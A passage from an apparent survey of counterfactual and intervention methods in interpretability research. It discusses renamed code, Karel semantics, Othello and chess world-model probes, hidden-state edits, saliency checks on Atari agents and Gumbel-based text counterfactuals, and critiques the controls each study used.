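Unlike the usual counterfactual, this edit changes the model's answer but not the correct one, so the pair shows what the model relies on that it shouldn't. The two programs are not closely matched, because one renaming changes every use of a name and the edits accumulate. The average edit distance (the number of small insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other) was 74 for Python and 327 for TypeScript. Positions in the two versions no longer line up, so Lucchetti and Guha worked only with the last token, a marker that is the same in every prompt.

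Averaging the difference between the hidden states for the original and edited programs gives a vector, which was then added to the hidden states for held-out edited programs. In the smaller model, with one billion parameters, this corrected 90% of the Python errors caused by renaming types, against 10% for a random vector. It corrected only 24% of the errors caused by renaming variables, against 17% for a random vector. A vector computed from TypeScript programs corrected 85% of the Python errors caused by renaming types.

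Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the model has a general mechanism for predicting types, and that the edits stop it from recognising the task, probably by pushing the prompt outside its training distribution. That may be right, but the edited programs also share unusual placeholder names such as `Type0`. A vector that merely cancels the effect of these names could correct many of the same errors and also transfer between languages. Renaming types to ordinary but different names would help distinguish these explanations.

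Changing the names in a program can lower a model's accuracy even when the task is to predict the program's output. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) replaced only the names in 96 fairly complex programming-contest solutions. When the new names were hard to tell apart, such as long strings of similar characters, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 68.7% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 80.2% to 56.4%. Confusing names may be harder to keep track of, so the drop alone does not show that the original names revealed the answer.

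In a second, more direct test, Le and colleagues gave the same programs new inputs with different correct outputs. GPT-4o gave the *old* output in 13 cases on the original code, 5 with the hard-to-distinguish names and 2 with misleading names. The model had apparently memorised some outputs, and familiar names helped trigger them. This is a problem for counterfactuals that change a number in a well-known program, because a model that recalls the old answer may hardly respond to the edit.

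### Changing what the instructions mean

One can also change the language and leave both the program and the network alone. Jin and Rinard (2023) did this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, using Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. Their programs have no loops or branches and use five instructions (move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker, pick one up). They trained a 350-million-parameter transformer on examples of starting and finishing grids followed by a program that turns one into the other. Given new grids, it wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time.

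Jin and Rinard then trained probes on the network's hidden state after each instruction to read the robot's direction, its position relative to the start and whether it faced an obstacle. The network's training text never shows these intermediate states. The probes did fairly well, but the hidden state might have contained only a list of the instructions so far, and the probes might have learned to work out from it where the robot was.

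To test this, they kept the programs and hidden states but reassigned the meanings of the instructions. They reran each program under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict the resulting states. If the hidden state were just a list of instructions, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the old. For a fair control, the new meanings must come from the existing instructions (no diagonal jumps, for example), and instructions must combine in the same way as before.

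The table shows accuracy for the robot's current state, as a geometric mean over the three properties.

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Accuracy fell in every case, which counts against the simple list. The full reassignment exaggerates the drop, though. Under the original meanings, the two marker instructions don't change any of the three properties. After the reassignment, every instruction turns or moves the robot, so the new states are harder to work out from a list. Swapping left and right avoids this problem, and accuracy then drops by only 1.7 to 5.9 points.

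The prompt includes the finishing grids, which match the original meanings and not the new ones. A hidden state that held the instructions and a copy of those grids could also favour the original meanings without tracking the robot step by step.

### What a changed number can miss

The chains Wu and colleagues used have no branches, so changing a number can change only the value passed along the chain. In a program with an `if`, a new number may also make the other branch run, but then the condition's truth value and the program's answer change together.

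In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) separated the two, using rules in plain language instead of code. Their basic prompt has the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", eight examples and a number above 5, so the answer is "dog". They patched the last token with activations from three other prompts. The results below are for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google.

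| Source of the patch | Condition in the source | Answer in the source | Patched answer, layers 20–22 | Patched answer, from layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of 5 or less | false | cat | cat | cat |
| "Dog" and "cat" swapped in the rule | true | cat | dog | cat |
| Both changes | false | dog | cat | dog |

In the last row, the source prompt and the basic prompt both have the answer "dog", but patching the source into the basic prompt in layers 20 to 22 produces "cat". In those layers, the patch carries the information that the condition is false, which the basic prompt's rule then turns into "cat". From layer 23, the patch carries the answer itself. Changing only the number gives "cat" in both ranges of layers, so it could not have revealed this difference. The same pattern met a strict criterion, fixed in advance, in 17 of 18 combinations of three models and six languages. Changing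 a number and swapping the outputs of an `if` and its `else` would produce the same four versions in Python.

The way a program expresses its control flow affects language models' accuracy. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, rewrote programs without changing their behaviour. Unrolling loops (writing out every repetition) sharply reduced accuracy in all the models they tested. Swapping the branches of an `if` also caused large drops, even for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, which were nearly perfect on the original programs.

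Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, looked for the source of the loop effect inside Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They paired each loop with an unrolled version with the same inputs and answer, and ran every program to confirm the answer. In programs that update two linked variables, the network's support for the right answer was similar in both versions up to layer 21, then grew more in the loop version.

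Copying the outputs of two late feed-forward blocks from the loop run into the unrolled run closed 82.6% of the gap in the right answer's score, compared with 29.5% when one such output came from a random program. Copying from the loop run corrected only 13 of 70 wrong answers, so other parts of the network must matter too. Changing a number inside the loop would not have revealed this difference, because both runs would still have processed a loop.

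## Counterfactuals generated by a simulator

A Python interpreter computes all the effects of editing a line of code, and a game engine can do the same for a changed move. The experimenter goes back to an earlier point in a legal game and plays a different legal move, and the engine applies the rules to produce the new position. The list of moves proves that the position is reachable.

For a network that reads lists of moves, the procedure is:

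1. Take a legal game and stop just before move *t*.
2. Have the simulator list the legal moves and the position each one leads to.
3. Pick one move that changes the variable under study, such as the colour of a particular disc, and one that leaves it alone.
4. List everything else that differs between the two positions. If the list is too long, try another pair.
5. Pick a second move that leaves the variable alone, to measure how much the network's activations differ between any two legal moves.
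6. Run the network on each version and compare or patch the activations from move *t* onwards. Earlier activations are identical in all the runs.

### One flipped disc and its control

In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) used this approach to test whether Othello-GPT's hidden state follows the rules as a game unfolds. They searched legal games for moves that flip exactly one disc, the target disc. For each move, they looked for a control, another legal move by the same player in the same position that doesn't flip the target disc. They call a control strict if the new disc and every disc it flips are off the target disc's row, column and diagonals. Of 4,000 single-flip moves, 3,194 had a strict control.

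A short game shows what these pairs look like. Black opens at D3, White replies at C3 and Black plays F5. White now has discs on C3 and D4, Black has discs on D3, D5, E4, E5 and F5, and White has five legal moves. Suppose the variable under study is the colour of D3.

| White's move | Disc it flips | Role in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| D2 | D3 | the event |
| E3 | D3 | none, because it also flips D3 |
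| F4 | E4 | control, but E4 is on a diagonal with D3 |
| D6 | D5 | control, but both squares are in D3's column |
| F6 | E5 | strict control |

The boards after D2 and F6 differ on four squares.

| Square | After D2 | After F6 |
|---|---|---|
| D3 | white | black |
| D2 | white | empty |
| E5 | black | white |
| F6 | empty | white |

Any pair of this kind differs on at least four squares, because the two moves put new discs on different squares, the event flips the disc under study, and the control must flip at least one other disc to be legal. Using several pairs helps to isolate the disc under study. White has two moves that flip D3 and three that don't, which makes six pairs, and D3 is the only square that differs in all of them. But in every pair, the control still turns some other black disc white.

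Cao and colleagues ran a board probe on 1,000 events with strict controls, 40 at each of 25 points in the game. The probe classifies each disc as "mine" or "theirs" from the point of view of the player to move, so these labels swap after every move even for discs that stay the same colour. Comparing the board before and after a move would mix this swap with the flip. The control avoids this because the same player moves next in both branches. At the disc under study, the probe's readings in the two branches differed by 13.98 logits on average, which is a factor of about 1.2 million in the odds.

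The hidden state therefore encodes which disc has flipped, but the probe can't show whether the network uses the new colour to choose its next move. Cao and colleagues leave causal tests to later work. One such test would be to patch between the two branches, although a patch could carry information about all four squares.

### One changed move in a whole game

They also built a larger set of 34,546 branches from 3,923 games. Each game splits at one move into up to nine branches: the move actually played, two other legal moves and up to six illegal ones. The illegal moves break the rules in different ways, such as using an occupied square or failing to trap any disc. After the split, every branch copies the remaining moves of the original game, so any two branches of the same game differ in exactly one token.

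The copied moves may be illegal after the replacement. In the short game above, Black can answer D2 with D1, which traps the white discs on D2, D3 and D4. If F6 replaces D2, D1 traps nothing and is illegal. So a branch with a legal alternative is guaranteed to be reachable only up to and including the changed move. Cao and colleagues also had Othello-GPT generate new moves for each branch after the split. Beyond eight moves, the hidden states in the illegal branches were about as far from those of the original game as those in the legal control branches were. These branches differ in many tokens, so later differences can't be attributed to the first changed move alone. The regenerated moves can also be illegal, because they come from the network and not from a simulator.

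Othello-GPT mostly follows the rules, and 885 of the 1,000 games it generated were legal throughout. A linear probe on the hidden state distinguished legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94. (AUROC is the chance that a random illegal move scores higher than a random legal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) A simpler detector, which needs no labelled examples of illegal moves, measures how much the hidden state changes from one move to the next and flags unusually small changes. Its AUROC was about 0.68, or 0.75 when the researchers converted the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation with a small number of active features. At the threshold they chose for the original activations, the detector wrongly flagged 37% of the legal controls.

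The second legal control provides a baseline. When Cao and colleagues scored one legal alternative against the other, the probe's AUROC was 0.49, close to chance, so replacing the original move is not enough to make the new move look illegal. But Othello-GPT was trained on random legal play, in which all legal moves are about equally common and illegal moves never occur, so the probe might be detecting moves that are unfamiliar in that position, whether or not they break a rule. Repeating the test on a network trained on tournament games could help distinguish unfamiliar moves from illegal ones, because strong players hardly ever choose some legal moves.

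### Two move orders, one board

A simulator can also change the input without changing the board. In Othello, the openings D3, C3, C4 and C4, C3, D3 both lead to a board with black discs on C4, D3, D4, D5 and E4 and white discs on C3 and E5. White moves next and can only play C5 or E3. A network that tracks only the board should make the same predictions after either opening.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues turned this into a test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They simulated 1,000 random games and collected boards that at least two games had reached by different routes. For each pair of routes, they sampled 30 continuations from the network after the first route, using only moves it gave a probability above 1%. They scored the pair zero if the network gave any of those moves a probability of 1% or less after the second route.

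Vafa and colleagues tested two versions of Othello-GPT, both trained by Li and colleagues. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00, although the two do similarly well on standard tests such as the share of predicted moves that are legal. In a second test, Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the network's moves with random legal ones. Replacing 1% of moves cut the share of fully legal games from 100% to 66% for the championship version, and replacing 10% cut it to 5%. The random-game version stayed at 97% or higher.

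The test that gave the championship version a score of zero is harsh. With a 1% threshold, a move with a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other counts as a failure. The test boards also come from random games, so many are off-distribution for this network. In real tournaments, the order of moves may reveal something about the players and what they will do next, so even a perfect predictor might not treat the two routes identically. However, the replacement test, which doesn't depend on the threshold, also suggests that the championship version tracks the board poorly away from familiar games.

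Pairs of move sequences that reach the same board would make a useful control for patching. If patching a component from one sequence into the other changes the prediction, the component carries information besides the current board.

### Legal games chosen to cause errors

The simulator's list of legal moves can also serve as a search space. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess networks on lists of moves and had an automated opponent play White against them. The opponent plays only legal moves, chosen to make the network reply with an illegal one. Every game starts from ten moves taken from the network's training data.

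The table shows results for a network trained on ten million random games. On ordinary test games, 99.86% of its moves were legal.

| How White picks its legal move | Games in which the network fails | Failures by illegal move | Failures by wrongly ending the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own favourite | 17.2% | 6.0% | 9.2% |
| The move the network finds least likely | 51.6% | 25.6% | 3.7% |
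| The move that makes a board probe most wrong | 54.1% | 13.4% | 38.2% |
| At random | 67.3% | 9.3% | 16.4% |
| The move after which an illegal reply is most likely | 97.2% | 44.5% | 50.2% |

The last two columns don't add up to the first. Balogh and Jelasity also list malformed moves as a type of error, which may account for some of the rest.

The probe-based strategy tests whether the network relies on the board that the probe reads. If it does, positions that confuse the probe should also lead to illegal moves. The strategy made the probe less accurate but caused fewer failures than random play. Only 14% of the illegal moves it produced were legal on the board the probe read, so the probe's misreading could explain only those. Training the network and the probe together made the probe almost perfect, but the strongest attack still succeeded in 97.6% of games. Balogh and Jelasity conclude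 that the probed board has little causal role in choosing moves.

That conclusion is too strong for two reasons. If we count only illegal moves, the attack on the probe did somewhat better than random play (13.4% against 9.3%). More importantly, the probe reads the last layer, from which the network directly computes its prediction. A network could use the board in its middle layers to work out the legal moves and no longer need it in the last layer. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether earlier layers represent the board. Other researchers have edited the hidden state in those layers and changed the predicted moves.

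These games are reachable but often far from typical. Networks trained on large collections of good games looked much more reliable until Balogh and Jelasity started from 30 random moves by each player. The strongest attack on a network trained on 16 million human games then succeeded 86% of the time, up 48 percentage points. Many of the networks also failed abruptly once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. A legal game can therefore cause an error because it is long or unusual, rather than because of any single feature of the board.

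### Rewriting the state of a video game

Simulators had already exposed a similar problem in interpreting game-playing agents. Researchers often explained these agents with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's output. One way to make such a map is to blur part of the image and measure how much the output changes, but the blurred image doesn't correspond to any state of the game.

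*Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) rebuilt three Atari games so that an experimenter can pause a game, edit its state and resume. The program then draws the screen from the new state. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) used Toybox to check explanations based on saliency maps. It found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used such maps, and only three of the claims had further experimental evidence.

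In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. The map was bright around a gap in the wall, which fits a popular claim that agents learn to aim at such "tunnels". If so, shifting the whole wall sideways should move the bright area with the gap. Instead, the area's brightness changed with the wall's position. Tosch and colleagues tested the behaviour directly by leaving a single brick in a column. Their agent hit the ball to much the same places whatever the brick layout, instead of aiming for the nearly finished tunnel.

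In Amidar, a maze game with enemies, the saliency map highlighted the displayed score. Atrey and colleagues fixed the score, reset it, randomised it or made it count down. These changes reduced the agent's reward by varying amounts but hardly changed the score's brightness on the map. The map also suggested that the agent watches nearby enemies, yet moving enemies closer barely changed their brightness.

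ToyBox guarantees a consistent picture of the game, but the state it shows may not be reachable in play. For example, one edit starts Amidar with 3,000 points already on the display. Such unfamiliar screens may partly explain why the agent played worse. The comparison with the maps still holds, because the maps did not reflect changes that clearly affected the agent.

### Replaying a language model's random choices

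English has no engine that can take a changed sentence and work out how it would have continued. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, use the language model itself for this. A language model gives every possible next token a score, converts the scores to probabilities and picks a token at random. An equivalent method adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each score and picks the highest total:

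next token = the token *w* with the largest score(*w*) + noise(*w*)

All the randomness is now in the noise, so an experimenter can keep the noise and change the model. Given an existing sentence, the method first draws noise that would have made the original model produce it. It then runs the altered model with the same noise to generate a new sentence.

Suppose the scores are 2 for "Paris" and 1 for "Rome", and the noise is 0.3 and 0.9. The totals are 2.3 and 1.9, so the model writes "Paris". If an edit to the model swaps the two scores, the totals become 1.3 and 2.9, and it writes "Rome". If the noise is 1.5 and 0.1 instead, both the original and the edited model write "Paris", with totals of 2.5 and 2.1 in the edited model.

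Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 XL after an edit meant to move the Louvre to Rome. They generated a counterfactual for each of 75 sentences that placed the museum in Paris. Rome appeared in 54.6% of the counterfactuals, and Paris remained in 45.4%. The 45.4% may overstate how often the edit fails, because the noise comes from sentences that said "Paris" and therefore tends to favour that word. Other details changed too. In one sentence, the museum's founding moved from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became a pope. Counterfactuals for unrelated Wikipedia sentences also differed from the originals, by an edit distance of 10–15%. The other methods of altering a model that the researchers tested had larger side effects.

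Some of this drift occurs because a language model's scores for every later word can change once one word differs, even with the same noise. A pope is also a more plausible founder for a museum in Rome. The method does not keep the rest of the sentence matched or guarantee that it is grammatical.

The counterfactual also depends on the choice of noise. Suppose a model gives "Paris" 50%, "Rome" 25% and "Cairo" 25%, and an edit changes these to 20%, 50% and 30%. One way to sample is to lay the three probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and pick a random point. The point 0.72 falls on "Rome" before the edit and on "Cairo" after it, even though "Rome" gained the most. With Gumbel noise, a sentence that had "Rome" before the edit would always keep it. The two methods produce the same probabilities as each other, both before and after the edit, so sampling cannot show which counterfactual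 is right. Ravfogel and colleagues justify using Gumbel noise partly by its long use in models of human decisions.

*Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the method to student writing and uses the recovered noise to control how closely the new text follows the original.

### Differences that legal play cannot remove

Atrey and colleagues borrow the term "fat-hand" for an intervention that unintentionally changes other relevant things. If one Othello move flips the disc under study and another doesn't, the resulting boards differ on at least four squares, so swapping one move for the other is always somewhat fat-handed. Averaging over many pairs of boards helps only if the other differences vary from pair to pair.

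Going further back in the game gives the simulator more freedom. In Othello, it could search for two whole games whose final boards differ in a single disc. Their move lists would probably differ in several places, so matching the boards more closely may make the inputs less similar for a network that reads moves. In chess, a longer history can separate variables that look inseparable. If White's king leaves its starting square and later returns, every piece can end up where it was before, but White can no longer castle.

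A random simulator is also unlikely to produce rare positions. Cruz had to compose the double-mate positions because no real puzzle contained one. A search for such positions may produce ones that are strange in other ways. Even a large sample of random play can be unbalanced because of how the data was prepared. Cao and colleagues' Othello dataset was sorted alphabetically and cut off at 45 megabytes, so only 10.78% of its games open at E6, instead of a quarter.

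Some variables never vary independently, however long the simulator runs. Every Othello move adds one disc, so after *n* moves the board has *n* + 4 discs. If one component of a network tracks the number of discs and another tracks the number of moves, a researcher cannot distinguish them by comparing any two legal games.

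## Editing the hidden state instead of the input

An experimenter can keep the list of moves fixed and edit the hidden state that the network computes from it, which can separate variables that are linked in legal play. This may be the only way to change the colour of a single disc, because Othello-GPT's token for a square is the same whichever player moved there and however often the disc has flipped since. The four centre squares also have no token to edit.

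When Black opens an Othello game at D3, the centre disc on D4 turns black, and White can reply at C3, C5 or E3. If D4 were white and nothing else changed, C3 would be illegal and White could play C5, D2, D6, E3 or F4. No game reaches that board after one move. But if the network works out legal moves from a board in its hidden state, changing D4 there should make it predict these five moves.

### Gradient steps on a probe

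Li and colleagues introduced this kind of test for Othello-GPT. They first trained a probe to read the board. For the edit, they kept the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activations until the probe read the board they wanted:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here x is the hidden state at the latest move, L is the probe's error against the target board, and α is the step size. The probe has two layers and at best misclassified 1.7% of squares. Linear probes for black, white and empty always misclassified more than 20%.

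Editing one layer was not enough because the hidden states at earlier moves still reflect the original board, and later layers use them. In one example, the probe showed that C4 had changed colour after the edit, but the next layer changed it back. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit at every layer from a chosen starting point to the last, and starting at layer 4 worked best.

To score an edit, they counted the legal moves on the target board, took that many of the network's top predictions, and added the number of illegal moves among them to the number of legal moves missed. Each illegal move included takes the place of a legal one, so errors always come in pairs. In the example above, predicting C3 instead of F4 would count as two errors.

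The test set had 1,000 target boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot. The edit reduced the average error from 2.68 to 0.12 on the reachable boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 on the unreachable ones, so it worked at least as well on the unreachable boards. An error of 0.12 means about one wrong move in every 17 boards.

### Adding a single direction

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler edit by changing the labels the probe predicts. The rules for a legal move are the same for both players, so the network only needs to represent which discs belong to the player about to move. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, against about 75% for one trained on black, white and empty. Because "mine" and "yours" swap after every move,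 no single direction in the hidden state stands for "black" throughout the game.

The edit then needs no gradient steps. It adds the probe's direction for the desired state of the square to the hidden state at every layer:

x′ = x + α p

In the D3 game, White is about to move, so p is the direction for "D4 is mine". Nanda and colleagues also erased discs by adding the direction for "empty". The table shows average errors over 1,000 cases for each kind of edit.

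| Edit | Nothing changed | Gradient steps | Added direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Every erased disc leaves a board with one disc too few for the number of moves. Yet erasing had the lowest error of all.

The edit also worked on 1,000 late-game positions, with an error of 0.11. But in these positions, the correct set of legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network also has simpler ways of finding legal moves when few squares are empty. An edit can therefore show that the network uses the board without ruling out other methods.

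### Sorting target boards by exhaustive search

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, tested how far such edits depend on the rules of the game. They trained the same kind of network on standard Othello and three variants, then compared three ways of editing it:

- **Pseudoinverse injection (PI)** makes the smallest change to the hidden state that moves a linear probe's reading to the target board. It edits one layer.
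- **Gradient steering (GS)** takes 100 gradient steps on a nonlinear probe and repeats this at every later layer, much as Li and colleagues did.
- **The inverse map (IM)** is a small network trained to predict the hidden state from the board, the reverse of a probe. Its output for the target board replaces the whole hidden state at the latest move, in one layer.

If f is the linear probe, W its weights, z the hidden state and s\* the target board, PI computes

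z\* = z + α W⁺(s\* − f(z))

where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, which converts a change in the probe's reading into the smallest change in z that produces it. None of the three methods uses the correct moves for the target board, so none can simply learn to produce them.

Brodjian and colleagues measured success mainly with an "edit index". It considers only the squares where the edit should change whether a move is legal. If e is the prediction's error on those squares according to the edited board, and u its error according to the original board, then

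edit index = (u − e) / (u + e)

The index is 1 if the prediction matches the edited board and −1 if it still matches the original. A prediction three times as far from the original as from the edited board scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. A second score, fidelity, is the fraction of the error over the whole output that the edit removes. An edit counts as successful if the index is at least 0.4 and fidelity is at least 0.25.

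For each game, one disc was flipped in each of 1,000 positions reached after 20 moves. An exhaustive search then looked for a legal sequence of moves that ends on the resulting board with the same player to move. The search determined whether such a sequence exists in all but 4 cases in standard Othello and all but 51 in one variant. In standard Othello, about 44% of the flips gave a reachable board.

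The variants change two rules. With "adjacent" placement, a player may place a disc on any empty square next to one of their own, including diagonally. In the "no flipping" games, a disc never changes colour. The table shows the edit index.

| Game | Target boards | PI | GS | IM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 441 reachable | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Standard | 555 unreachable | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
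| Adjacent, flipping | 335 reachable | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| Adjacent, flipping | 614 unreachable | 0.35 | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Adjacent, no flipping | 1,000 unreachable | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flipping | 1,000 unreachable | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

In standard Othello, all three methods work about equally well on reachable and unreachable boards. This supports the result of Li and colleagues, using three different edits and an exact check of every target. Reachability makes some difference with adjacent placement and flipping, where IM scores 0.78 on reachable boards and 0.61 on unreachable ones.

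Every method fails without flipping, and poor probes are not the cause. In the game with standard placement and no flipping, a linear probe recovers the board perfectly, even from an untrained network, because each square always receives the same colour and the occupied squares therefore determine the whole board.

### Two discs at once

The failures in games without flipping could suggest that edits need a reachable target. In these games, the number of moves fixes how many discs of each colour are on the board, so changing one disc's colour always gives an unreachable board. Brodjian and colleagues therefore swapped the colours of one black disc and one white disc, which leaves the counts unchanged. In the game with adjacent placement and no flipping, some of the resulting boards are reachable.

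IM succeeded on the reachable boards, with an index of 0.88 and a fidelity of 0.78. On unreachable two-disc boards, its index was still 0.65, but its fidelity was only 0.08, so the edit disturbed the rest of the prediction. PI and GS failed on both kinds of board.

The original inverse map had to cover every stage of the game. A map trained only on positions after 20 moves edited single discs with an index of 0.86 and a fidelity of 0.75, although no game can reach any of those boards. The network could therefore respond correctly to unreachable boards, which points to the method of writing them into the hidden state as the cause of the earlier failure. The specialised map worked only at nearby points in the game where the same player was to move. With the other player to move, its index was below −0.2.

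A failed edit is only weak evidence that a network cannot handle the target. PI and GS failed even on reachable two-disc boards, where the network must give sensible predictions when they occur in ordinary games.

The game with standard placement and no flipping has no legal two-disc edit, because the colours form a fixed checkerboard. Brodjian and colleagues point out that the training games contain no information about how a disc of the wrong colour would behave. The network does not have to represent colour separately from the square, so it may have no separate colour representation to edit.

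### Removing a chess piece

For chess, *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* reports a similar edit. Karvonen found the piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece and square from the hidden state, leaving the list of moves unchanged. For example, if the network was about to move White's pawn from c2, he subtracted the direction for "my pawn on c2". He then sampled five moves in each of 5,000 positions and checked them against both the real board and the board without the piece.

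| Network | Edited? | Legal on the real board | Legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | no | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers | yes | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers | no | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers | yes | 81.8% | 90.4% |

The rise from about 41% to over 90% is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of the unedited network's illegal moves involve the removed piece, so an edit that merely stopped the network from choosing that piece would also raise the legal rate. The fall to 85.4% on the real board is more informative. In the 16-layer network, at least 6.6% of the sampled moves (92.0 − 85.4) must be legal only with the piece gone, such as moving another piece onto the vacated square. Suppressing the removed piece would not by itself make its square a legal destination.

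The edit had side effects too. After Karvonen removed the c2 pawn, the probe's picture of the other pawns also became less distinct.

Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, studied how strong such an edit should be. Instead of sampling moves, they added up the probability that the network gives to every token that would be legal on the edited board. This "legal move probability mass" uses the whole prediction, so it also registers small changes. Across the first 25 moves of 500 games, they varied the edit's length relative to that of the hidden state and found that only a narrow range worked well. For move x, the middle of the range is approximately

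0.3 + 0.7e^(−x)

The value is 0.56 at the first move, 0.33 at the third and close to 0.3 afterwards. At a suitable strength, such as 0.3, the edit succeeded 92% of the time after the first move. Stronger edits may overwrite other information in the hidden state, so a weak result at one strength is little evidence of whether the network uses the board.

### Random directions and placebos

Any large enough change to the hidden state will alter the output, so an edit needs a control. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, compared probe-based edits with random vectors of the same length in almost 500,000 interventions. The network's top choice stayed the same in 98.75% of cases with the random vector, but in only 0.05% with the probe's direction. The probe's direction also raised the total probability of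 moves that were legal on the target board from 0.41 to 0.89.

They also tried adding the network's own hidden state from six tokens later in the game. The mass was only 0.55 on the original board and 0.62 on the later one. Although the added vector came from a legal position, adding it to the existing hidden state mixes two boards, so the result isn't evidence against ordinary activation patching, which replaces one activation with another.

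A random vector is an easy control to beat because most random directions have little to do with anything the network computes. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* uses a more demanding control. It studies absolute pins, in which a piece cannot leave a line because its own king would then be in check, in a 270-million-parameter chess network. The network plays without search and predicts the value of a position as one of a set of ranges, or buckets.

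A linear probe identified pins well above the baselines, and changing the hidden state along the pin direction changed the predicted value. The placebo was a direction for the broader concept of a king in line with a bishop, rook or queen. Every absolute pin requires this alignment, which also often occurs without a pin. The two directions were almost at right angles. At the same strength, the placebo had a larger effect than the pin direction.

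This means that a large effect, even one that random vectors do not match, cannot establish that the network responds to pins in particular. Nor does this prove that the network ignores pins, since alignment matters in chess and the network may well use it.

The edits often moved the predicted value into another bucket but rarely changed the recommended move. This would happen if an edit raised or lowered the value of every move by a similar amount. The probe was most accurate at different layers from those where edits had the most influence, both in this network and in a 9-million-parameter version.

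### Moving a verb into a clause

Grammar provides sentences where a correct edit should make no difference, a control that most board-game edits lack. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, 2021) used their method AlterRep to edit BERT's hidden state for sentences such as "The skater the officers love [blank] happy". The missing verb should be "is", to agree with "skater". "The officers love" is a relative clause, a clause that describes a noun, and a verb inside it would agree with "officers".

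Researchers changed BERT's hidden state at the blank so that it represented a word inside the clause. If BERT uses clause boundaries the way English grammar does, it should then favour "are". No grammatical reading of the sentence puts the missing verb inside the clause, so the edited state is comparable to a board position that no legal game can reach.

AlterRep works in three steps:

1. It trains a series of linear classifiers to tell words inside relative clauses from words outside. Each gives a direction in the hidden state, at right angles to the others. The experiments used eight.
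2. It splits the hidden state into its components along these directions and everything else.
3. It gives every component the sign for "inside" or "outside", multiplies it by a chosen strength, and adds everything else back unchanged.

Suppose one component is −0.5, where negative means outside. At the strength they used, 4, the "inside" version has +2 and the "outside" version has −2. Even the "outside" version, which agrees with the sentence, makes the component four times its original size, so some of the effect could come from the size of the change. They report similar trends at other strengths.

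The training sentences also had to keep relative clause boundaries separate from other features. All their verbs were in the past tense, where singular and plural usually look the same, so the classifiers could not pick up number from the verb. The same words appeared both inside and outside relative clauses. For example, "liked the book" is part of a relative clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies".

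In some test sentences, the two nouns were both singular or both plural, as in "The skater that the officer loves [blank] happy". Moving the verb into the clause should not change the answer in these sentences, but a direction that simply favoured "are" would cause errors. Edits using ten random sets of directions served as a comparison.

They concluded that every layer contained information about clause boundaries, but that BERT used it in line with English grammar only in the middle layers. In the 12-layer version, directions learned from one type of relative clause also affected predictions for other types, which would be hard to explain if the directions captured only the wording of one template.

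### General rules or a push on the output

An edit that represents an unreachable board may succeed because the network applies general rules to whatever board its hidden state represents, or because the edit directly raises the scores of certain moves, without the network computing them from the board. Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues extended their edits to the last layers, which are close to the output, so their low error rates alone do not show which explanation is correct.

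Editing one layer at a time helps to test whether an edit works by directly changing the scores. Such an edit should work in the last layer, where no further processing can undo it. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, took two legal moves from the same position and edited the hidden state after one to represent the board after the other. When they edited the middle layers, the network's scores came close to those it gives after the other move, especially early in the game. Editing the last two layers had no effect, even though a probe there read 99.5% of squares correctly.

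Other networks show a similar pattern. In standard Othello, PI and IM both stopped working after the sixth of eight layers. In Karvonen's 8-layer chess network, 85.5% of moves were legal on the target board after an edit to the fifth layer alone, compared with 42.5% after an edit to the last layer and 41.0% without any edit.

Hazineh and colleagues also found that edits had no effect in a one-layer Othello network, and concluded that the network does not use the board. But an edit made after the only layer leaves no later layer to compute the legal moves, so it may fail for the same reason as edits in the last layers of deeper networks.

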